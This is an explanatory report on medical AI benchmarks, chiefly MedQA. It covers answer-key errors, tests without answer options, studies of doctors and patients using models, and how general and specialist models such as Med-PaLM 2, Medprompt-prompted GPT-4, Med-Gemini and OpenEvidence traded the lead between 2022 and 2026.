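Neither figure is a strict limit. When a question's picture is missing, a model can often answer from the text alone, as GPT-4 did in the official self-assessments. This could help explain how o1-preview reached 96.0%. But when the answer key is wrong, a model gains the mark only by giving the wrong answer. It might do so because it made the same mistake as the question writer or because it had seen the key. Above about 95%, a higher score may therefore have little to do with being better at medicine.

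Researchers still use the original keys, which makes new scores comparable with old ones. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) kept all 1,273 test questions and their keys. It checked that each key's letter matched the text of its answer, which catches clerical errors but not medical ones. The paper also states that MedQA was not chosen as a comprehensive measure of clinical reasoning.

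### Taking away the right answer

A multiple-choice exam always lists the right answer, so a candidate can find it by elimination. Several teams have changed this to see how much the models depend on having the answer listed.

The largest test removed the answer options from MedQA, MedMCQA and Medbullets questions. *From Small to Large* reports that the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9% when they had to write their own answers. Individual models lost about 24 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the most accurate model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%.

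Part of the drop comes from the questions, because an answer key written for a list of options can be too narrow for free answers. In the ALS case described earlier, the keyed answer is SOD1. A model given no options might reasonably name C9orf72, a gene that causes inherited ALS more often in people of European descent, and the judge would mark that answer wrong. An independent expert agreed with the judge on 49 of 50 verdicts, so the judge seems to have applied the key accurately. People would also score lower without options, but the study did not measure by how much.

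The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, had the largest drops, at 40.0 and 37.6 points. The researchers suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the answer options. That would fit MedGemma's large gains on the exams it had trained on and the smaller model's modest gain elsewhere. But two medical models are too few to confirm this, the largest drop for a general model was close behind at 36.8 points, and MedGemma 4B's drop on the Medbullets questions alone was about average.

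Other tests keep the list but make every option wrong. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks fell from about 63.2% to 28.5% when "none of the above" replaced the right answer. The paper draws a parallel with human test-takers, so some of the difficulty may lie in the format. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, accuracy also fell substantially when none of the options was correct, except for the medical model Med-Phi, which improved in Polish but not in English.

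*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test of four newer models on 100 MedQA questions. Shuffling the options made no detectable difference to three of them. Grok 4.3, for example, scored 96% in the original order and 95% after shuffling. The researchers then removed either the right option or the information about the patient, and told the models they could decline to answer. The best models still chose a wrong option about one time in ten, and the worst about one time in five.

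These failure rates are much lower than the earlier results might suggest, though the tests are not directly comparable. They would still matter in a clinic, where the true diagnosis may not be among those being considered. A normal MedQA score does not measure whether a model can decline to answer when no option is correct, since declining never earns a mark.

When the right answer is among the options, GPT-4's confidence is a useful guide to whether its answer is correct. On the official practice questions, Nori and colleagues compared the probability GPT-4 gave its chosen option with how often it was right. When that probability averaged 96%, GPT-4 was correct 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was correct only 55% of the time at similar confidence. This could make GPT-4's answers more useful to a doctor, even if both models had the same accuracy. But the result covers only multiple-choice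 questions, and the team notes that measuring confidence in long answers is an unsolved problem.

*AgentClinic* cites research in which adding a sentence designed to introduce a cognitive bias greatly lowered accuracy on MedQA questions. Putting one or more solved examples in the prompt recovered some of the loss.

### From exam questions to patients

A MedQA question gives the model all the relevant findings in one paragraph. In practice, a doctor has to obtain them by asking questions and ordering tests, and many of the answers and results turn out to be irrelevant.

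*AgentClinic* turns MedQA cases into simulated consultations, in which one model plays the doctor and has to question another model, playing the patient, before giving a diagnosis. It found that accuracy could fall, in an extreme case, to less than a tenth of what the same model scored on the original questions. A simulated patient may be more or less helpful than a real one, but the medical facts were the same, so the drop must come largely from having to collect them.

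Real people can have similar trouble getting help from a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked.

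When the models received the scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively, no better than the group that used other sources. Participants often left out important details and did not always pick up on correct suggestions. All three models are now old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. But a higher MedQA score alone would not solve the problem, since the models already gave mostly correct answers when they received the scenarios directly.

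Doctors know which details matter, but they don't automatically benefit from using GPT-4 either. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

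GPT-4 by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The researchers had given it a carefully written prompt, while the physicians who had access to it used it however they liked. The result supports the idea that exam scores reflect some real diagnostic ability. It also suggests that much of the benefit depends on how people use the model, as it did with Medprompt.

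*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025) reported a clearer benefit in a second trial. Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage patients, for example which tests or treatments to choose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, though they also spent longer on each case. Both trials graded physicians' answers to written cases, so they don't show whether patients would have been better off.

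## What the episode shows about when generalists overtake specialists

Generalist and specialist models took the MedQA record from each other six times between December 2022 and November 2024. How long the specialists led therefore depends on which scores count, and estimates of Med-PaLM 2's lead range from zero to eight and a half months.

### The record, date by date

When Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, Matias and Corrado (2023), in *Our latest health AI research updates*, gave its score as 85% and called this an 18% improvement on the first Med-PaLM. The figure was probably the unified model's 85.4%, which is 18.2 points above the earlier model's 67.2%. On 12 April, the Microsoft team published GPT-4-base's 86.1%, which was then the highest score. Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% appeared in the paper by Singhal and colleagues, two months after Google's announcement.

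| Published | Model | Type | MedQA score | Gain on the last record, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM, with voting | Generalist | 67.6% | |
| 14 March 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, as announced | Specialist | 85% | About 220 |
| 12 April 2023 | GPT-4-base, five random examples | Generalist | 86.1% | About 14 |
| 16 May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, exam-only variant | Specialist | 86.5% | 5 |
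| 28 November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Generalist | 90.2% | 47 |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini | Specialist | 91.1% | 12 |
| November 2024 | o1-preview | Generalist | 96.0% | 62 |
| June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Generalist | 97.4% | Smaller sample |

Three of the six changes in the record were by 14 questions or fewer, which could easily be chance. Med-Gemini's margin falls to about seven questions when compared with the 90.6% that GPT-4 reached with Medprompt's larger settings. Only Med-PaLM 2's first score, Medprompt and o1-preview clearly raised the record by more than the margin of error.

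Specialist models have not come close to the record since. In 2025, MedGemma 27B scored 87.7%, and the Barcelona team's medically tuned 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.8% with retrieval and 20 votes. DeepSeek-R1, a generalist, scored 94.4% with the same method. In 2026, the best specialist score was 89.6%, from the clinical product OpenEvidence. Gemini scored 97.4% in the same study.

### How Med-Gemini took the record back

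Med-Gemini is a family of medical models that Google built from its general Gemini models. To set the MedQA record, Saab and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 Ultra. They thought MedQA's training questions were poorly suited to teaching reasoning because each gives the correct option but no explanation. So they had a model write the explanations, some with web search results in the prompt and some without, and trained on those. They also trained on 260 long answers written by experts.

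The finished model can search the web while it answers a question:

1. It writes several chains of thought, each ending in an answer.
2. If the answers mostly agree, the most common one stands.
3. If they disagree too much, the model writes search queries meant to settle the disagreement.
4. The search results go into the prompt, and the model answers again.

On the question about the man with a wasted arm and a stiff leg, the attempts might split between SOD1 and SMN1. The model could then look up whether SMN1 mutations cause stiffness, find that they don't, and choose SOD1.

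Much of Med-Gemini's method resembles Medprompt, which also used model-written explanations and a vote over several attempts. Saab and colleagues cite Medprompt and argue that medicine calls for specialised prompting, fine-tuning or both. Google regained the record by combining a newer base model, medical training, repeated sampling and web search, so the 91.1% score can't show how much the medical training contributed. GPT-4 had no web access in the Medprompt tests. Web search also creates a contamination risk, since MedQA and its answers are freely available online.

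*GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety and performance report on that model, reports that Med-Gemini scored 84.0% with few-shot prompting. If that is right, search and repeated sampling added about seven points to Med-Gemini's score.

### Three lengths for the same lead

Med-PaLM 2's lead has at least three defensible lengths:

| Test of whether a generalist has overtaken | First generalist to pass | Length of Med-PaLM 2's lead |
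|---|---|---|
| Beats Med-PaLM 2's best score | GPT-4 with Medprompt | 259 days, or eight and a half months |
| Beats the score Google had announced | GPT-4-base | 29 days |
| Beats Med-PaLM 2 with five examples and no voting | GPT-4 | None on MedQA |

The 259 days from Google's announcement to the Medprompt paper include the 34 days in spring when GPT-4-base held the record, so Med-PaLM 2 held it for 225 of them. Someone following published records would have seen this figure, but it combines the time OpenAI needed to improve GPT-4 with the time Microsoft needed to find a good prompt.

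The 29-day figure leaves out most of the effect of prompting, because GPT-4-base saw five random examples and replied with a letter. But it depends on a difference of 14 questions and on a model that the public could not use. Google's exam-only variant, which scored 86.5%, may also have existed in March. If Google had announced that score then, GPT-4-base would never have held the record.

With five examples and no written reasoning, the public GPT-4 scored 81.4% and the unified Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7%. OpenAI released GPT-4 on the day Google announced Med-PaLM 2, so the specialist model did not start with a lead on this measure. But Med-PaLM 2 was slightly ahead on average over all nine tests, so neither model had a clear lead in medicine generally. The comparison also doesn't account for the possibility that medical training makes a model better at using elaborate prompts.

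The length of Med-Gemini's lead also depends on how it is measured. By published scores, it lasted a little over six months, until the Microsoft team reported on o1-preview in November 2024. Measured to o1-preview's release in September, it lasted between four and five months. With simple prompts, the lead ended within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and its system card reports 89.4% on MedQA with no examples, compared with 84.0% for Med-Gemini.

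That last comparison depends on who tested GPT-4o. Nori and colleagues gave it only the question and measured 84.4%, five points below OpenAI's figure and level with Med-Gemini. They used the August 2024 version, and their prompt may have differed from OpenAI's. A later independent test measured 88.2%, closer to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI and Nori and colleagues tested nominally the same model, but their results differ by 64 questions, which is more than most of the gaps that decided the record.

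None of the three lengths was very informative for a hospital in 2023, because Google at first gave only selected customers access to Med-PaLM 2 and most hospitals could choose only the public GPT-4. The comparison with equal prompts is the most useful for predicting when general models will catch up in another field, because it doesn't depend on when someone happens to put more work into the prompts.

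### Clinical products against general models in 2026

Specialist medical AI now reaches doctors mainly as a finished product. OpenEvidence is a chatbot for clinicians that cites the medical literature in its answers, and the company estimates that 40% of physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI comes from the publisher of a reference work that many doctors already consult. Two studies published in June 2026 compared such products with general models and reached opposite conclusions.

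Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published the first in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, describes how they compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models won on all three sets of questions:

- On MedQA, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. These percentages fit a sample of 500 questions, on which Gemini would have 39 more correct answers than OpenEvidence.
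- On HealthBench, which tests health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3%, Claude 77.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.
- On 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, doctors rated the general models' answers higher. Three of a panel of 12 doctors judged each answer without knowing its source.

The team added the 100 real queries after peer reviewers objected that general models may have trained on the answers to the two public benchmarks. A panel of three AI models had also graded the responses to those benchmarks. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and Adam Rodman, who directs AI programs at a medical education centre, took no part in the study, and both found the real queries its most convincing part. Ghassemi added that doctors may favour general models because those models write more fluently.

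OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It alleged "irredeemable methodological flaws" and an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that it had refused. UpToDate objected that the study used a small sample, had no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer and could not be reproduced by others. The researchers had released their grading rubric and some sample questions, but not the full set. Oermann told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required.

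The opposite result comes from Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Then 149 US physicians each saw pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty and chose the better one, or neither. The main measure was:

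win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

| Judged on | OpenEvidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7% | −1.5% | −2.1% | −21.1% |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6% | −13.7% | +3.5% | −19.4% |

OpenEvidence also came first on completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources, where its lead was largest, at +38.8%. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, physicians found OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and the two about equal in the remaining 40%.

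OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, emailed the physicians, ran the survey and paid those who took part, although the authors have no affiliation with the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted finished the survey. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it more strongly than the others did, although it also came out ahead among physicians without accounts. Length also influenced the ratings. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and every model did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

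The two studies disagree even on HealthBench. Oermann's team found OpenEvidence at least 14 points behind each general model there, while in the study by Feng and colleagues it had a win difference of +14.1% on accuracy. The way answers were judged is a more likely reason than the choice between human and AI judges. HealthBench normally gives marks for covering points on a list written in advance, whereas a doctor comparing two answers can prefer a focused one that leaves some of those points out. The choice of judge probably isn't the whole reason, because when Feng and colleagues had AI models judge the pairs from the main study, they too generally put OpenEvidence first. The studies also used different GPT and Claude versions, and OpenEvidence may have changed in the meantime.

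Feng and colleagues gave the general models web search but very little clinical instruction, and they warn that better prompts might improve the results. OpenEvidence had the benefit of all its makers' engineering. The comparison in the spring of 2023 was similarly uneven, with Google's best prompting used for Med-PaLM 2 and plain prompts for GPT-4. A method like Medprompt for clinical queries might close the gap, but nobody has published one that does.

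Some doctors use both kinds of tool. Rodman looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, gets better answers from OpenEvidence, partly because of its layout and references. The layout and references are advantages of the product that don't require a model with more medical training.

### Finance, programming and mathematics

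In finance, the general model was ahead before the specialist appeared. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues published *BloombergGPT* on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after GPT-4's release. Bloomberg had trained the 50-billion-weight model from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. BloombergGPT beat open general models of similar size on financial tasks. About six weeks later, Li, Chan and colleagues compared its published scores with GPT-4's in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On questions that require calculations from company reports, BloombergGPT scored 43% and GPT-4 scored 69%, or 76% with chain-of-thought prompting. BloombergGPT kept a small lead at picking out the names of people, places and organisations in financial documents.

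Bloomberg began its project when the best general models were much weaker. A specialist model that takes a year to build competes with the general models available when it is finished, which may already be better.

In programming, OpenAI built both the specialist and the generalist. Its *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the specialist, o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training on programming. OpenAI entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, using a strategy engineers had designed for the contest. The model wrote 10,000 solutions to each part of a problem, and a program chose which to submit. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal.

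OpenAI announced o3, its next general reasoning model, three months after the contest. On the same problems, o3 scored 396 points within the normal limit and without the handmade strategy. It had learned to check its programs, for example by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing the outputs. Because o3 was also a stronger model overall, the result shows that specialised training was worth less than one new generation of model, not that it was useless.

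In the mathematics olympiad, a general model overtook specialised systems within a year. In July 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 out of 42 on that year's problems, a silver-medal score. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language that a computer can check, and the systems took up to three days to solve one problem. In July 2025, a version of Google's general Gemini model scored 35, a gold-medal score, working in ordinary language within the students' time limit of four and a half hours per session. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35.

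The change from specialist to generalist was less complete than those scores suggest. Google had given its version of Gemini extra training on proofs, along with general advice on olympiad problems. Harmonic, which builds a specialised prover, also reported solving five of the six problems in 2025. Its formal proofs have the advantage that a computer can verify every step.

### Whether the next general model erases the lead

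If specialisation gives only a temporary lead, a general model with simple prompts should pass each specialist model within a year or so, and repeating the specialist training on a newer model should restore the lead for a while. MedQA fits both predictions. GPT-4o and o1-preview passed Med-Gemini within months, and Med-Gemini had earlier regained the record by using a newer base model. The programming contest also fits. In finance, most of the supposed lead over GPT-4 never existed.

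Specialising can still be worthwhile for a developer, because a lead of several months can be valuable and each new general model is a better starting point for the next specialist. Google's specialist models lost the MedQA record three times and regained it after the first two losses. The exchange ended after 2024 partly because scores near 95% leave little to gain on a test with faulty questions.

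MedGemma is a counterexample, since its smallest version easily beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on retina and tissue images. Saab and colleagues similarly found in 2024 that general Gemini models set records on some sets of medical images without any medical training, but that electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, needed a purpose-built component to turn the signal into something the model could use. General models catch up quickly in subjects their training data covers, but there is less reason to expect this for data that hospitals keep private or that rarely appears online.

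The OpenEvidence result may be another exception, but it is weak evidence because the company had a role in the study and the NYU result conflicts with it. The well-known cases from other fields are also a biased sample, because a general model beating an expensive specialist is more likely to make news than a specialist staying ahead.

### How much time prompting gained

Prompting can help a general model overtake a specialist sooner only if the general model scores below the specialist with a simple prompt and above it with a better one. GPT-4 did this on MedQA, where adding its own written reasoning was enough to outscore Med-PaLM 2 without retrieval or voting.

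One way to estimate the time saved is to find when a general model first passed 86.5% with only the question in its prompt. GPT-4o did so in May 2024, five and a half months after Medprompt, according to OpenAI's figures. The Microsoft team reported a lower score for GPT-4o, which would make o1-preview the first, nine and a half months after Medprompt. The time saved would be smaller if another general model passed 86.5% earlier.

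GPT-4 might have overtaken the specialist models even sooner. The Microsoft team's results suggest that about a quarter of the improvement between March and November 2023 came from a newer version of GPT-4. But the *GPT-4o System Card* reports that the final version of GPT-4 Turbo scored only 78.2% with no examples and about 81% with five, almost the same as the original GPT-4. If Turbo was no better at these questions, nearly all the gain came from prompting. In that case, Medprompt could have beaten Med-PaLM 2 as early as March, and the eight-and-a-half-month delay was mostly the time it took for someone to try it.

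Nori and colleagues had noticed in March 2023 that the effort needed for a good score "drops dramatically with each model generation". This limits how long a prompting method can matter and explains why prompting saved months rather than years. Developers of specialist models can use the same methods, as Google did with Med-PaLM 2 and Med-Gemini. Prompting therefore changes which kind of model leads only while one side uses it better.

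In the programming contest, by contrast, the specialist used an elaborate strategy and the generalist won without one. In finance, GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on company reports even before anyone added chain-of-thought prompting. Better prompting decided the result in medicine because the two models were already within a few points of each other. It could not have closed the 33-point gap that GPT-3.5 started with.

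### Whether exam questions are an easy case

MedQA suits general models unusually well. Its questions are in text, they cover material from public textbooks and websites, and a program can score an answer instantly, so a team can try dozens of prompts in a week. If these features explain why general models overtook specialist models early on MedQA, general models should do worst against specialist ones on tasks where the data is private or visual, or where only an expert can judge the answer.

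The results on retina and tissue images strongly support this. The programming and mathematics cases do too, in a different way, because developers can train general models intensively on any task where a computer can check the result. Olympiad proofs in ordinary language fit less well because human graders had to mark them, but the problems are still public and written as text.

The two studies of clinical products reached different results. Feng and colleagues used new questions from working doctors and had experts judge the answers. The specialist won, as one would expect if exams overstate the ability of general models. In the NYU study, the general models also won on real queries, and their lead over OpenEvidence was larger on HealthBench conversations than on MedQA. If exam questions were the main reason for their success, their lead should have been smaller on HealthBench.

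Another team could settle part of this disagreement with fairly little work, because Feng and colleagues have released their questions, answers and ratings. The team could give the general models the kind of prompt that Microsoft developed for GPT-4 and have independent specialists compare the new answers with OpenEvidence's. It would need to do this soon, because developers may include the released questions in the training data of their next models.
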